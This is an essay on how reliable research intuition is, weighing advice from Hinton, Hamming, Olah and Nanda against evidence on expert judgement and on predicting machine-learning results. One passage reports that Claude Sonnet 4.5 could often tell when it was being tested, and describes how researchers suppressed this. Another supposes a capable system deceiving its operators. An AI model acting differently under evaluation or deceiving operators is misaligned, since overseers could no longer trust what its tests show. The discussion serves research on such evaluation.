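# How reliable research intuition is, and how far advice from successful scientists can be trusted

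## Research intuition and the advice to trust it

Research intuition is a judgement about a problem, an idea or a next step that a researcher cannot fully justify when making it. Researchers depend on such judgements because most of the evidence on whether a project was worth doing arrives after somebody has done it. Prominent scientists often tell beginners to depend on them too. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks (programs that learn from examples by adjusting a very large number of internal values), gave a version of this advice some years before the prize. The computer scientist Andrew Ng was interviewing him for an online course in deep learning, the field that trains neural networks with many layers, and asked what newcomers should do. Hinton summed up his answer as "read enough so you start developing intuitions, and then trust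 your intuitions."

Hinton's longer answer began with advice from his own adviser to read some of the literature, but not much of it. He acknowledged that most people recommend reading for several years before developing ideas of one's own, and that this might suit some researchers. But he said "creative researchers" should read until they notice something that everybody seems to be doing wrong, then work out how to do it right and keep at it when other people tell them it is no good.

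He had an argument for keeping at it. If your intuitions are good, you should follow them and you will eventually succeed. If they are bad, "it doesn't matter what you do," so you may as well trust them. Decision theorists call this a dominance argument. One option does better in one case and no worse in the other, so you can pick it without knowing which case you are in. That is much of its appeal, since beginners have very little idea whether their intuitions are any good. But the argument works only if a person with bad intuitions has nothing better to follow, and a beginner with a competent supervisor may well have something better.

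Ng remarked that there is no way to know whether the people who call an idea nonsense are right. Hinton disagreed, saying that if you think an idea is really good and others call it complete nonsense, you are onto something. His example was his work with Radford Neal on variational methods. These methods, now standard in machine learning, approximate probability calculations that are too slow to do exactly. Hinton mailed an explanation to a former student, who showed it to two colleagues. They concluded that the writer was either drunk or stupid, though Hinton conceded that his explanation may have been part of the problem.

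He was more guarded in *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton* (2024), which the Nobel Prize organisation recorded in Stockholm that December. He doubted that he was in a good position to give advice, but told young researchers to hold on to an unusual idea until they have figured out why it is wrong, adding that most such ideas are wrong. Unlike his earlier advice, this rule doesn't treat other people's scorn as a good sign, and it includes a point at which to stop. He still told researchers to ignore what others say. He traced his own readiness to do so partly to a radio programme he heard at about the age of nine on continental drift, a theory that nearly all geologists dismissed and that turned out to be correct.

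### Intuition and taste

Researchers also talk about "taste", in both a narrow and a wide sense. Chris Olah (2021), in *Research Taste Exercises*, defines it roughly as the ability to choose good problems to work on. Neel Nanda, who like Olah studies the inner workings of neural networks, uses it for the intuitions and good judgement that guide every open-ended decision in a project, of which the choice of problem is only the most visible. The wide sense is more useful here, so "research taste" will mean the whole set of intuitions and judgements that guide these decisions, and "a research intuition" will mean a single item in that set.

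Suppose a first-year doctoral student in machine learning has four months and two possible projects. One is a small change to a training method that raised accuracy on a standard test from 81 to 82 per cent in a pilot run. The other would investigate why a small network, which the student was training for another purpose, made no progress on one type of question for days and then mastered it within an hour. The student feels that the second project is the better bet, but can say only that the jump looks like structure rather than noise. That feeling is a research intuition. It may come from the dozens of learning curves the student has looked at, from half-remembered papers, or from boredom with the first project, and the student probably can't tell which.

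Picking the oddity takes taste in Olah's sense. In Nanda's sense, the student keeps using taste for the next four months to decide whether to repeat the run with different random starting values before doing anything else, which follow-up experiment would distinguish two explanations, and when a dull result is a reason to quit. Not all of this is gut feeling. Nanda's definition of taste also includes explicit knowledge of how the systems work, a picture of what the field needs, and some conviction. The student could reason out that a second run comes first, but the hunch about structure is hard to reach by reasoning.

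Olah passes on a test from Rachel Prudden, which is to imagine that another group has already published the paper and ask whether you are excited to read it. This is a good way to separate your intuition from pride of ownership, but it adds no evidence about whether the intuition is right.

### Other advice from successful researchers

Richard Hamming (1986), in *You and Your Research*, put far less weight on feeling. Hamming, a mathematician best known for error-correcting codes, had spent thirty years at Bell Laboratories. He told an audience at Bell Communications Research that anyone who wants to do important work has to work on important problems, and that the average scientist spends almost all his time on problems he believes are unimportant. Hamming considered a problem important when there was a reasonable way to attack it, so he excluded time travel, teleportation and antigravity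 despite their enormous consequences. By that standard, whether the student can reproduce the oddity on a small network and work out what causes it matters more than how striking it looks.

Hamming's other habits followed from this. He kept Friday afternoons, a tenth of his working time, for large questions such as what computers would do to science. He said great scientists keep in mind 10 to 20 important problems they don't yet know how to attack, and drop everything else when they find a way to attack one. He said they also have courage, and can believe a theory enough to go ahead with it while doubting it enough to notice where it fails to fit. Like Hinton, he was wary of reading too much, and he thought a very clever colleague who read everything in the library would never have an effect named after him for that reason. He differed sharply from Hinton about other people, and thought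 that those who worked with their office doors open, and put up with the interruptions, ended up with a better sense of what was worth doing.

Some advice is blunter. In a reply collected by Olah, the machine learning researcher Christian Szegedy wrote that most of his research errors came from listening to the criticisms of mentors he respected, and that most of his best work began as something everybody called useless or uninteresting. Sergey Gorbunov advised students not to listen to established researchers, and noted that this advice could be used against itself. Nanda comes close to the opposite view. He thinks it is normal for beginners to rely heavily on mentors or established directions while their own judgement develops. Even Hinton has given advice that hardly relies on intuition. In an article from the University of Toronto, he tells young researchers to compare the number of people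 making AI systems better with the much smaller number trying to keep them from getting out of control, and to ask where they could make the most impact.

### Three claims behind the advice

When a successful scientist tells a beginner to trust intuition, and the beginner listens because of the success, the exchange rests on three claims:

1. Intuitions carry information about outcomes. When a researcher feels that one project is more promising than another, it really does turn out better more often than chance would allow.
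2. Successful researchers have better intuitions than other researchers.
3. Successful researchers know what made them succeed and can pass it on.

Any of these claims could be true while the others are false, though they are easy to confuse. For example, everyone's hunches might be mildly informative, with the prizes going to those who work hardest or have the best colleagues. Or some people might be excellent judges of problems without knowing how they do it, much as native speakers follow rules of grammar they couldn't state.

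Hamming argues that great scientists are more than lucky mainly because they succeed repeatedly. Einstein did several first-rate things, and so did Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory; luck alone would seldom strike the same person so often. This is decent evidence against pure luck but much weaker evidence for superior intuition, because Hamming describes other things in the same lecture that would also produce repeated success. His department head told him that he would be surprised how much he would know if he had worked as hard as the statistician John Tukey for as many years, and Hamming concluded that knowledge and productivity grow like compound interest. He also thought that working in a place where everybody expected good work had helped him a great deal. And his own judgment of talent was mixed. He was sure early on that Richard Feynman would win a Nobel Prize, but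 he would also have fired a colleague named Clogston, who went on to invent the Clogston cable and then had a steady stream of good ideas.

It is even harder to tell from Hamming's stories whether he could pass on what made people succeed. At Bell Laboratories he used to ask the chemists at lunch what the important problems of their field were, and later why they weren't working on them. They soon stopped welcoming him. Months later one of them, Dave McCall, told him that the remark had got under his skin and had been well worth thinking about. McCall became head of his department and a member of the National Academy of Engineering. Hamming never heard the others' names mentioned again, which he attributed to their inability to ask themselves the question. But McCall had also told him in that conversation that he hadn't changed his research, so if the question helped him, it had not yet done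 so by moving him to a more important problem. Hamming was more careful about open office doors, which he said correlated with later success, though he could not prove that they caused it.

Hinton tells beginners to trust their own intuitions and says nothing about trusting his. So his advice depends on whether the hunches of someone who has read a little and tried almost nothing contain useful information, and his own record is poor evidence about that. The quality of an expert's intuitions matters much more to a student who adopts a mentor's judgement in place of their own.

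### Statistical terms

Testing any of these claims takes a few ideas from statistics. One is the base rate, which is how often something succeeds among all cases. If one in ten oddities like the student's leads to a publishable finding, the student's estimate should start at one in ten and then be adjusted for what is known about this particular oddity. Hinton says in the *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton* that most ideas which defy the consensus are wrong, which means that their base rate of success is low. A hunch that picks out projects with a three-in-ten chance of success, when the ordinary chance is one in ten, is still well worth having even though it will be wrong most of the time.

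Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the share of judgements that prove right. Of the hunches that a well-calibrated student holds with 70 per cent confidence, about seven in ten come true. Calibration differs from accuracy, which is how well judgements match what later happens. If one project in ten succeeds, someone who gives every project a 10 per cent chance is well calibrated but no help in choosing between two of them. Nanda's impression from mentoring is that people become confident in their intuitions long before those intuitions are correct, which would make them badly calibrated. He doesn't think this is wholly bad, since confidence helps people persist through setbacks, and watching a few cherished ideas fail tends to correct overconfidence.

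Selection bias is error that comes from seeing an unrepresentative sample of cases. Journals and conferences mostly publish ideas that worked, so a student who learns from papers what a promising idea looks like rarely sees the ideas that looked just as promising but failed. Survivorship bias is selection bias in which the missing cases are people who failed or left. For example, researchers who were wrong to ignore their mentors are less likely to be around to answer a question about research taste. Olah warned of survivorship bias in his reply to Szegedy, though he also saw a lot of truth in what Szegedy had written.

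Hamming acknowledged that he had "a biased sample" on whether becoming a great scientist is worth the effort, because he had asked people who had succeeded but had never dared to ask those who had not. The same omission weakens what he said about courage. If forgotten scientists were brave just as often, bravery does not explain why others became famous. He did consider some people who fell short, including mathematicians at Bell Laboratories whom he thought abler than himself, but he supplied the reasons for their failure himself, already knowing how their careers had gone.

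Hamming said that the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton had ruined more good scientists than any institution had created, because people were superb before they arrived and "only good afterwards". He blamed early fame, which he said makes it hard to go back to the small problems from which large ones grow. He may have been right, but the decline could also be regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme results, which are partly luck, to be followed by less extreme ones. An institute that hires people for extraordinary work will hire some who had just been unusually lucky, and their later work would on average look worse even if neither the institute nor fame harmed them. Separating the two explanations would require a comparison with scientists whose early work was equally brilliant but who never joined the institute, and Hamming offered none.

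## How research intuition is learned

The student who felt that a sudden jump in a learning curve looked like structure had already seen dozens of learning curves. Herbert Simon, an economist and psychologist who helped found the field of AI, would have traced the hunch to them. In his account of skilled intuition, a cue in the situation gives the expert access to information in memory, and that information provides the answer. Intuition, he wrote, is "nothing more and nothing less than recognition." You do the same when you notice that a friend on the phone sounds tired, even if you can't name what you noticed in their voice.

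Much of the early evidence came from chess. Adriaan de Groot found that grandmasters quickly identified the most promising moves, while mediocre players often never considered them. William Chase and Simon later estimated that a master can recognise 50,000 to 100,000 patterns on sight. *Expertise in Decision Making* (Larrick and Feiler, 2015) describes experiments in which masters who glanced at a board recalled it better than novices, but only when the position was one that occurs in real games. When the experimenters arranged the pieces at random, the masters' advantage disappeared, so it did not come from good memory alone.

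If intuition is recognition, it can't be better than the experience it comes from. So before trusting someone's hunch, you would want to know what they have had the chance to learn.

### Kahneman and Klein

In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein (2009) tried to work out when professional intuition deserves trust. They had started from opposing views and expected to disagree.

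Gary Klein belonged to a tradition called naturalistic decision making, whose members study experts at work and tend to admire them. He and his colleagues interviewed commanders of firefighting companies and found that they usually thought of only one option, though the researchers had expected them to choose between two. The commanders imagined carrying it out, changed it if they noticed a problem, and moved on to another only if they couldn't fix it. Other researchers in this tradition studied nurses who could tell that a premature baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back positive, but couldn't explain how they knew. By asking the nurses about particular cases, the researchers found a set of cues. Some were not in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs in adults. The researchers later taught these cues to new nurses.

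Daniel Kahneman came from the "heuristics and biases" tradition, whose members look for systematic errors in judgement. The tradition grew out of a 1954 book by Paul Meehl, who compared clinicians' predictions with those of simple statistical formulas in about 20 studies and found that the formulas were more accurate in almost all of them. As a young man, Kahneman had assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt sure that he could tell how each would turn out. Statistics from the training school showed that the assessments were nearly worthless, but he still felt certain about them.

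His first study with Amos Tversky tested researchers' intuition about sample size. They asked experienced statisticians and methodologists, including two who had written statistics textbooks, how many cases they would use in various realistic studies. The experts relied on their intuition and chose badly, ignoring rules they knew. Researchers make this decision all the time, so lack of practice doesn't explain the failure. The reason is probably that a study with too few cases often gives an unclear result, and nobody tells the researcher that the sample was too small.

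Kahneman and Klein ended up agreeing on most points, including two conditions necessary for developing skilled intuition. The first is a valid environment, in which observable cues are reliably linked to outcomes. The second is an adequate opportunity to learn those cues, through long practice with quick, unambiguous feedback. Burning buildings and sick babies show early signs of what is about to happen. Stock prices mostly don't, because traders would already have acted on any public information that predicted a change. Kahneman and Klein put long-term political forecasts in the same class as stock prices, because in Philip Tetlock's research highly educated specialists did no better than untrained newspaper readers.

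A valid environment can still be very uncertain. Good poker players lose many hands, but they reliably find the better bets. So research can be a valid environment even though most new ideas fail. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) provides some direct evidence that research contains learnable cues. It describes a language model, Scientific Judge, that learned from citation counts to pick the better of two papers. What it learned carried over to papers from later years and to fields it had not trained on, which would be hard to explain if there were no pattern to find. But citations measure what other researchers chose to build on, and the model compared existing papers, while a student choosing a project has to judge before there is a paper.

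Feedback can also be quick and clear but misleading. Kahneman and Klein borrow the example of an early twentieth-century physician who often had a hunch that particular patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, without washing his hands between patients, so he infected them and his predictions came true. The psychologist Robin Hogarth called settings in which people learn the wrong lesson from experience "wicked". A research group could become mildly wicked if its leader gave the projects he believed in to his best students, and then took their success as proof that he judged projects well.

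### Confidence and uneven skill

Kahneman and Klein argue that no inner signal reliably distinguishes real recognition from a guess. Confidence depends largely on how consistent the available information is, so several weak pieces of evidence that repeat each other can make people very confident. People also replace hard questions with easier ones without noticing. For example, when people are told that a student could read fluently at four and are asked to guess her university grades, most guess grades as impressive as her early reading, although the two are only loosely related. Researchers may similarly judge whether a project will work by how exciting they find it.

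Experience doesn't necessarily fix this. Larrick and Feiler describe a study in which information technology professionals and undergraduates answered numerical questions about the professionals' field. For each answer, they gave a range that they were 90 per cent sure contained the truth. The professionals' estimates were more accurate, but their ranges were also narrower, and both groups' ranges contained the truth less than half the time. Weather forecasters are much better calibrated. When those in one study gave a 90 per cent chance of rain, it rained 90 per cent of the time. They make a forecast every day and find out within 24 hours whether they were right.

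One person's skill also varies from task to task. Kahneman and Klein call this "fractionated expertise" and consider it the norm. Auditors may be expert at checking money owed to a company and much worse at spotting fraud. Weather forecasters predict temperature better than hail. In a review of which professions develop real expertise, James Shanteau listed physicists and mathematicians among those that do, and personnel selectors and college admissions officers among those that don't. A physics professor who also chooses doctoral students does both kinds of work, and their judgment may be more reliable about physics than about applicants.

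The student's hunch also combines two judgements. One is that the curve is unusual, which the student has learned to recognize by seeing dozens of ordinary curves. The other is that the curve is worth four months of work. That is a prediction about what happens to people who pursue unusual curves, and the student may never have seen that happen. Because the two judgements feel like one, being good at the first may make the student too confident in the second.

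### Feedback on four research decisions

Kahneman and Klein did not apply their conditions to choosing research projects, but the table does, comparing four decisions. The largest is the choice of an agenda, a line of work made up of many projects. The counts in the last column are rough and assume someone who deals with at least one bug each working day, finishes one or two experiments a week and completes two projects a year.

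| Decision | Delay of feedback | Clarity of feedback | Outcomes seen in five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a bug | Usually minutes, sometimes hours | High if the program crashes, low if it runs and gives wrong results | More than 1,000 |
| Choosing the next experiment | Hours to days | Moderate, since noise or a hidden bug can look like a real result | 250 to 500 |
| Choosing a project | Months | Low, since the idea, its execution and luck all affect the result | About 10 |
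| Choosing an agenda | Years | Very low, since the field changes in the meantime | One or two |

The count for bugs is conservative. Alaboudi and LaToza (2021), in *An Exploratory Study of Debugging Episodes*, watched 30 hours of recordings of 11 professional developers, who ran into a defect about once every eight minutes of programming. Most defects took less than a few minutes to fix, though a few took more than 100 minutes. Each defect also provided several small lessons. In *Edit-Run Behavior in Programming and Debugging* (2021), a companion analysis of similar recordings, developers changed and reran their programs an average of seven times before fixing a defect, and each round took about a minute.

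Debugging also takes place in a fairly valid environment. *Theory of Troubleshooting* (Starr and Storey, 2026) describes a study in which 12 professional engineers diagnosed 27 real bugs and gave essentially the same explanation of each error, so there was a stable fact for them to learn. It also describes Iris Vessey's finding that expert programmers often start without any theory of the cause. They picture how the correct program would behave and notice where the actual one differs, which sounds a lot like recognition.

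This skill is harder to learn in machine learning, where a program with a bug can run to the end without an error. *torchtest2* (2026) examines 28 reported problems with programs written in PyTorch, a widely used software library for training neural networks. Thirteen stopped the program with an error, nine were silent, meaning they produced no error, and six were questions rather than bugs. One of the silent bugs shuffled the training examples and their labels separately, so the labels no longer matched the examples. The bug may also be in a library rather than in the researcher's own code. *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (2026) points out that silent bugs in libraries are likely to go unnoticed and persist in the software that uses them. A student who doesn't find the bug may decide that the experiment was a bad idea, and so learn the wrong lesson about the project.

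Choosing a project gives far less to learn from. In *Research Taste Exercises*, Olah writes that properly testing a research idea often takes months, so researchers get only a few pieces of feedback on their taste each year. He also estimates that someone who puts effort into brainstorming will have tens or hundreds of ideas for each one they try, so most hunches are never tested.

Researchers also see only the outcomes of the projects they choose. Larrick and Feiler point out that managers learn how the people they hired turn out but not how the rejected candidates would have done, so it is hard to know whether their reasons for hiring predict performance. Similarly, if the student investigates the odd learning curve, nobody may ever find out what the small improvement in the training method would have led to, so the student can't tell whether the investigation was the better choice, even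 if it goes well.

Competition may make things harder still. Larrick and Feiler discuss American football teams, whose scouts can judge college players well but can't consistently outdo each other, because every team has invested in the same skill. Something like this probably happens in crowded parts of machine learning. If everyone can see that a project is promising, several groups may already be working on it, so the student needs the rarer ability to see promise that others have missed.

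### Nanda's account of how taste develops

Nanda compares learning research taste to training a neural network. Taste starts out poor and improves with many varied, high-quality examples, which come from research experience. He thinks talent is important but that people mostly learn their taste. But examples are scarce because, although a researcher can often find out within hours or days whether an experiment was well designed, it may take months to find out whether the idea behind it was any good.

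So he expects the parts of taste used in fixing code, designing a particular experiment and interpreting a plot to improve first. Those used in choosing problems and setting a direction should take much longer, and he tells beginners not to blame themselves for this. He bases this expectation on his own research and mentoring, not on a study that tracked researchers over time, but it is what one would predict from Kahneman and Klein's conditions.

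Nanda is more optimistic than they are about how far skill in one part of research helps with another. He regards good judgement as a fairly general skill, because the same knowledge of a field and ways of thinking about it inform many decisions. Fractionated expertise is a reason to doubt this. Both views may be partly right. Years of running experiments can help someone choose a project by teaching them to rule out those that could never work, but not which of the workable ones will turn out to matter. Nanda expects much less transfer between fields. He says research taste from elsewhere often translates poorly and can bring unhelpful habits, which is in line with Larrick and Feiler's conclusion that expert performance seldom carries over to a new domain.

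Nanda also argues that a finished project can teach you more than whether it succeeded. You can ask whether it failed because of bad luck, poor execution or a poor choice of project. You learn more from each project this way, if your answers are right. Larrick and Feiler warn that people tend to credit success to their own judgement and blame failure on circumstances. Someone who does this consistently could go through many projects without learning anything about their judgement.

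Researchers don't have to learn everything first-hand. Medical students start with what thousands of earlier studies have established, then practise on patients under supervision. A junior researcher can likewise learn from papers, colleagues and a mentor, who can react to ten ideas in an afternoon. These reactions usually make clear what the mentor thinks, but whether they are also evidence about the quality of the ideas depends on how the mentor's own judgement was trained.

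### How much ten projects can show

How long would it take to find out whether a researcher is good at choosing projects? Suppose the researcher predicts whether each project will do better than a typical one, and that coin flips would be right half the time. At two projects a year, the researcher would have 10 outcomes after five years, with, say, six correct predictions.

Someone guessing by coin flip would get at least six of ten predictions right 38 per cent of the time (386 of the 1,024 equally likely outcomes). A researcher who makes ten predictions every five years, each with a 60 per cent chance of being right, would get five or fewer right in 37 per cent of those periods. A score of exactly six is only about 1.2 times as likely from this researcher as from the coin-flipper, so it is weak evidence of skill.

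To tell them apart properly, you have to decide how often you are willing to be wrong. A common choice is a test that a coin-flipper would pass only 5 per cent of the time and a real 60 per cent judge would pass 80 per cent of the time. Statisticians call this a one-sided 5 per cent test with 80 per cent power. The number of predictions it needs is approximately

n = [(1.645 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.842 × √(0.6 × 0.4)) ÷ (0.6 − 0.5)]² ≈ 152.

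The numbers 1.645 and 0.842 are the bell-curve values for the 5 per cent and 80 per cent targets. The square roots measure how much a single right-or-wrong prediction varies for each judge, and the divisor is the difference in skill. Making about 150 predictions would take 75 years at two a year. With one or two predictions a week about the next experiment, the same test would take one and a half to three years.

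The more often a researcher's predictions are right, the fewer are needed to demonstrate skill. Fewer than 20 would be enough to identify someone who is right 80 per cent of the time, though that is still about nine years of projects. Someone who is right 55 per cent of the time would need about 600. Acquiring the skill could take less time than demonstrating it, so a researcher could become a better judge over ten projects without anyone being able to prove it from the score.

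Counting right and wrong predictions also leaves out how much each success is worth. One major discovery might make up for nine failed projects, so the best researcher in a department might not have the highest hit rate. But a record that depends on one big success is even harder to interpret, because the success could have been luck. After three years, a junior researcher would have about six outcomes, too few for the researcher or a supervisor to tell from the record whether the researcher's intuitions deserve trust.

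### Claims about future AI systems

A further problem for AI safety research, which aims to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm, is that some of its most important claims are about systems nobody has built. Suppose a researcher has a hunch that a certain training method will stop a much more capable system from deceiving its operators. The hunch can't be decisively tested until such a system exists, and if it is wrong, the researcher may find out through the harm the research was supposed to prevent. By then it may be too late to learn from the mistake, and even a harmless failure would provide only one outcome to learn from.

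However, much of the field studies existing models, where feedback can be reasonably fast. In a December 2025 talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda explained how his team tries to take advantage of this. He wanted to help artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, go well, but there was no AGI to test ideas on. So the team picks "proxy tasks", which are objective tasks on current models that should indicate progress towards that goal.

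His example was Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model that could often tell when its developer, Anthropic, was testing it. This made its good behaviour in the tests hard to interpret. Anthropic's researchers compared the model's internal activity on prompts about being in a test with its activity on prompts about talking to a real user, then subtracted the difference. This seemed to stop the model from treating the evaluation as a test, so they could try to measure its behaviour again. Nanda noted that this kind of study had not been possible a year earlier, because it needed more capable models. Some hunches about future systems therefore become testable as models improve.

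But it matters what the feedback measures. Nanda's team spent most of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, a technique for breaking a network's internal activity into parts that people might be able to interpret. At first they tried to improve a score for how well the parts could reconstruct the original activity, but Nanda doubts that he learned much in the first half of the year. They made more progress when they asked what the technique was useful for. It was quite good at suggesting explanations that researchers hadn't thought of, but simpler methods beat it when researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change. The team now explores freely for about two weeks, then looks for an objective task to check whether it has found anything true and useful. This gives the team some feedback on a direction long before the agenda is finished.

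The choice of proxy is the weak point. Researchers can get plenty of practice at a task on current models without learning whether success at it predicts anything about future ones, which may again take years to find out. Nanda accepts that a proxy is useful only if it tracks the goal. In a comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the post that accompanied the talk, one reader went further and suggested that the route to impact is nearly impossible to work out in advance for the most important breakthroughs. The reader asked people to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict how their theories would change the world before they had invented them. This is a fair objection to judging every project by its expected route to impact, though Nanda leaves room for curiosity. But these examples invite survivorship bias, because they leave out the work that had no foreseeable use and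 came to nothing.

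## How well researchers predict results

One researcher finishes too few projects for anyone to tell skill from luck. Experimenters can get around this by asking many researchers to predict the same results, which have already been measured or soon will be. These experiments test whether researchers' intuitions help predict results, and a few also test whether more successful researchers predict better.

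### Choosing between two published methods

The most direct test in machine learning comes from Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*. They gave researchers descriptions, without results, of two methods with the same aim, such as two ways of tricking a chatbot into breaking its safety rules. They then asked which method had won on more of a set of benchmarks, the field's standard tests for comparing methods. Both methods in a pair came from the results of a single conference paper, which made the comparison fairer.

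The 25 judges worked in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language. Each of the five topics, which included reasoning and ways to make language models more efficient, had five judges. On average the judges had written 18.6 papers, and 68 per cent had published on the topic they judged. They spent about nine minutes on each pair. Wen and colleagues took the majority vote of the five judges as the experts' answer. It was right on 22 of 45 pairs, or 48.9 per cent, about the same as chance.

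They also picked the best judge on each topic and combined those five people's answers, which raised the score to 60.0 per cent, or 27 of the 45 pairs. But they picked these judges after seeing the scores, so the higher score is not good evidence that a few people can predict results. If five people flip coins over nine pairs, one of them will usually get six or seven right. Choosing the luckiest coin-flipper on each topic would therefore give about 31 correct answers, more than the 27 from the best real judges.

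A language model did somewhat better than the panel. Wen and colleagues further trained GPT-4.1 on the outcomes of 6,000 earlier pairs and gave it summaries of relevant older papers. It was right on 29 of the 45 pairs, or 64.4 per cent. Its scoring rule was stricter than the panel's, because it judged each pair twice, with the order reversed, and got credit only if it was right both times. But 45 pairs are too few to be sure that the model was better. If we treat the two scores as independent, two equally good judges would differ by seven pairs or more about 17 per cent of the time.

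The panel's score is just as uncertain. The 95 per cent interval for 22 out of 45 is roughly 34 to 64 per cent, so the panel as a whole could still have useful skill. The result is stronger evidence against skill in the individual judges, because a majority vote should magnify any skill they have. If each judge were right 60 per cent of the time and their mistakes were independent, the majority would be right 68 per cent of the time and would score 22 or lower less than 1 per cent of the time. If each were right 55 per cent of the time, a score that low would happen about 10 per cent of the time. So the experiment is decent evidence against strong individual skill at this task, but it doesn't rule out slight skill.

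The judges matched their own panel's majority 75.1 per cent of the time, only slightly more often than if they had flipped coins. A majority of five always contains at least three of the votes. Coin-flippers would split 5–0 on one pair in 16, 4–1 on five in 16 and 3–2 on the other ten, so they would match their own majority 69 per cent of the time. Over 45 pairs, the difference is probably not just chance. The judges seem to have shared some leanings, but these did not lead them to the right answers.

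One of these leanings may have been towards mathematics. Wen and colleagues selected pairs in which the more mathematically complex idea had lost, and found that the human judges often picked it anyway. The trained model was much less easily misled. On all 1,585 test pairs, it was right 79.7 per cent of the time when the idea with more advanced mathematics won and 73.8 per cent when it lost. However, anyone who favours mathematical ideas will do badly on pairs selected because the mathematical idea lost, even if mathematics is a mildly good sign overall. The test is therefore good evidence that researchers favour mathematical ideas, but not that they would predict better if they stopped.

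The 45 pairs were also probably harder than most. Wen and colleagues call them a challenging subset in their introduction, though they later say only that they sampled within the five topics. The model also did worse on these pairs, scoring 64.4 per cent compared with 77 per cent on the full collection.

A more basic difficulty is that both ideas in each pair had already been published, so somebody had thought each one worth building and it had worked well enough to write up. A researcher's intuition may be most useful earlier, for rejecting ideas that would never have got that far. Suppose a researcher can pick the better of two random ideas two times in three. She goes through a large pile, keeps the 10 per cent she likes best, and then has to choose between two of those. If her ratings and the ideas' real quality both follow bell curves, she will now be right only about 57 per cent of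 the time. Her judgement is as good as before, but she rates all the remaining ideas highly, so her ratings are less help in choosing between them. A test that used only those ideas would make her judgement look little better than chance.

### Whether anyone could have predicted the results

The model's 77 per cent on the full collection suggests that the descriptions contain useful information, and that the judges' poor score wasn't simply because the results were unpredictable. The model probably wasn't just reproducing answers from its original training data, because it scored about 52 per cent before its extra training and each test pair included at least one idea published after that data ended.

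Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, tested language models but no human judges. They built 11,488 pairs of research ideas from public leaderboards, which rank methods by their benchmark scores, and trained a fairly small language model to pick the winner in each pair. It was right 77.1 per cent of the time, compared with 61.1 per cent for GPT-5, a much more capable general model with no special training for the task. An answer counted only if the model picked the winner with the pair shown in both orders, so random guessing would score 25 per cent.

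They sorted the pairs by how far apart the two scores were. The trained model was right 71 per cent of the time when the gap was about one standard deviation (a measure of how widely the scores on that leaderboard varied), and about 85 per cent when it was about two or three. Wen and colleagues removed ties but kept narrow wins, so some of their judges' mistakes may have been between methods that were almost equally good. Such mistakes matter less, because the researcher still ends up with a method nearly as good as the other.

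Some of this success may come from favouring newer ideas, since newer methods usually beat older ones. Most of Mule and colleagues' trained models strongly favoured newer ideas on the easiest pairs. One version generated justifications based on an idea being more recent, although the descriptions gave no dates. This shortcut would help with a leaderboard that covers many years, but not with two new ideas proposed at the same time.

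What the model learned also seems partly specific to its field. On pairs from areas such as speech synthesis and predicting the properties of molecules, its score fell to 45.7 per cent and GPT-5's fell to 46.0 per cent, so these pairs were probably harder. But the trained model also lost the 16-point lead it had over GPT-5 on language processing, and the best of the other trained versions was only three points ahead.

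So researchers' poor performance doesn't mean there was nothing to learn. Wen and colleagues' model trained on thousands of pairs with their outcomes, far more than a researcher sees from their own projects. Researchers also read about many other people's results, but a paper usually gives the method and its success together, so readers don't have to commit to a guess and don't find out how often they would have been wrong.

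### Rating ideas before anyone has tried them

A researcher choosing a project has to judge an idea that may not work at all. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) studied this situation in *The Ideation–Execution Gap* by having people carry out ideas that other researchers had already rated. The ideas were for new prompting methods, which are ways of wording or organising requests to a language model to get better answers. Human experts wrote some of the ideas, and an AI system built on the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated the rest.

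Si and colleagues asked 43 researchers which topics they preferred, then randomly assigned each one an idea from those topics. Nineteen received an idea from a human and 24 received one from an AI. They spent an average of 103 hours on the work and wrote it up as a short paper. They could change details such as the data they used, but not the method. Then 58 expert reviewers, who didn't know where the ideas had come from, scored the finished projects. The table compares their average scores, out of 10, with those reviewers gave the same ideas before anyone had tried them.

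| Score | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

Reviewers expected the AI ideas to be more effective than the human ones by more than a point, but the AI ideas turned out to be less effective by more than half a point. With only 43 ideas, the final difference between the groups could be chance. But the AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four measures. Harsher marking of finished papers can't explain this, because it would have lowered the human ideas' scores by as much. Something about the AI ideas led reviewers to overrate them before they were tested.

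To check whether reviewers could tell good ideas from bad ones within each group, which the averages don't show, Si and colleagues calculated correlations between the earlier and later scores, where 1 would mean a perfect match and 0 no relationship. For the human ideas, the correlation was 0.16 for the overall score and 0.02 for effectiveness. For the AI ideas, it was −0.09 for the overall score and 0.17 for effectiveness. The AI ideas that reviewers had first found most exciting tended to get lower excitement scores afterwards than the other AI ideas, with a correlation of −0.32.

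These figures are discouraging but very imprecise. With only 19 human ideas, the 95 per cent interval around a correlation of 0.16 runs from about −0.32 to 0.57, so the reviewers' first impressions could have been fairly informative. Reviewers also disagree with each other, which pulls the correlation towards zero even if their first impressions contain real information.

The reviewers' comments help explain what went wrong. Before the experiments were run, reviewers often assumed that a method would succeed and judged how good the resulting paper would be. One called an idea "pretty hard to predict" but thought it would make a solid paper if the experiments worked. After reading the results, reviewers noticed missing comparisons with existing methods, high computing costs and poorly designed experiments. Kahneman and Klein's point that people replace hard questions with easier ones seems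 to apply here, since it is easier to imagine a successful paper than to estimate how likely the experiments are to succeed.

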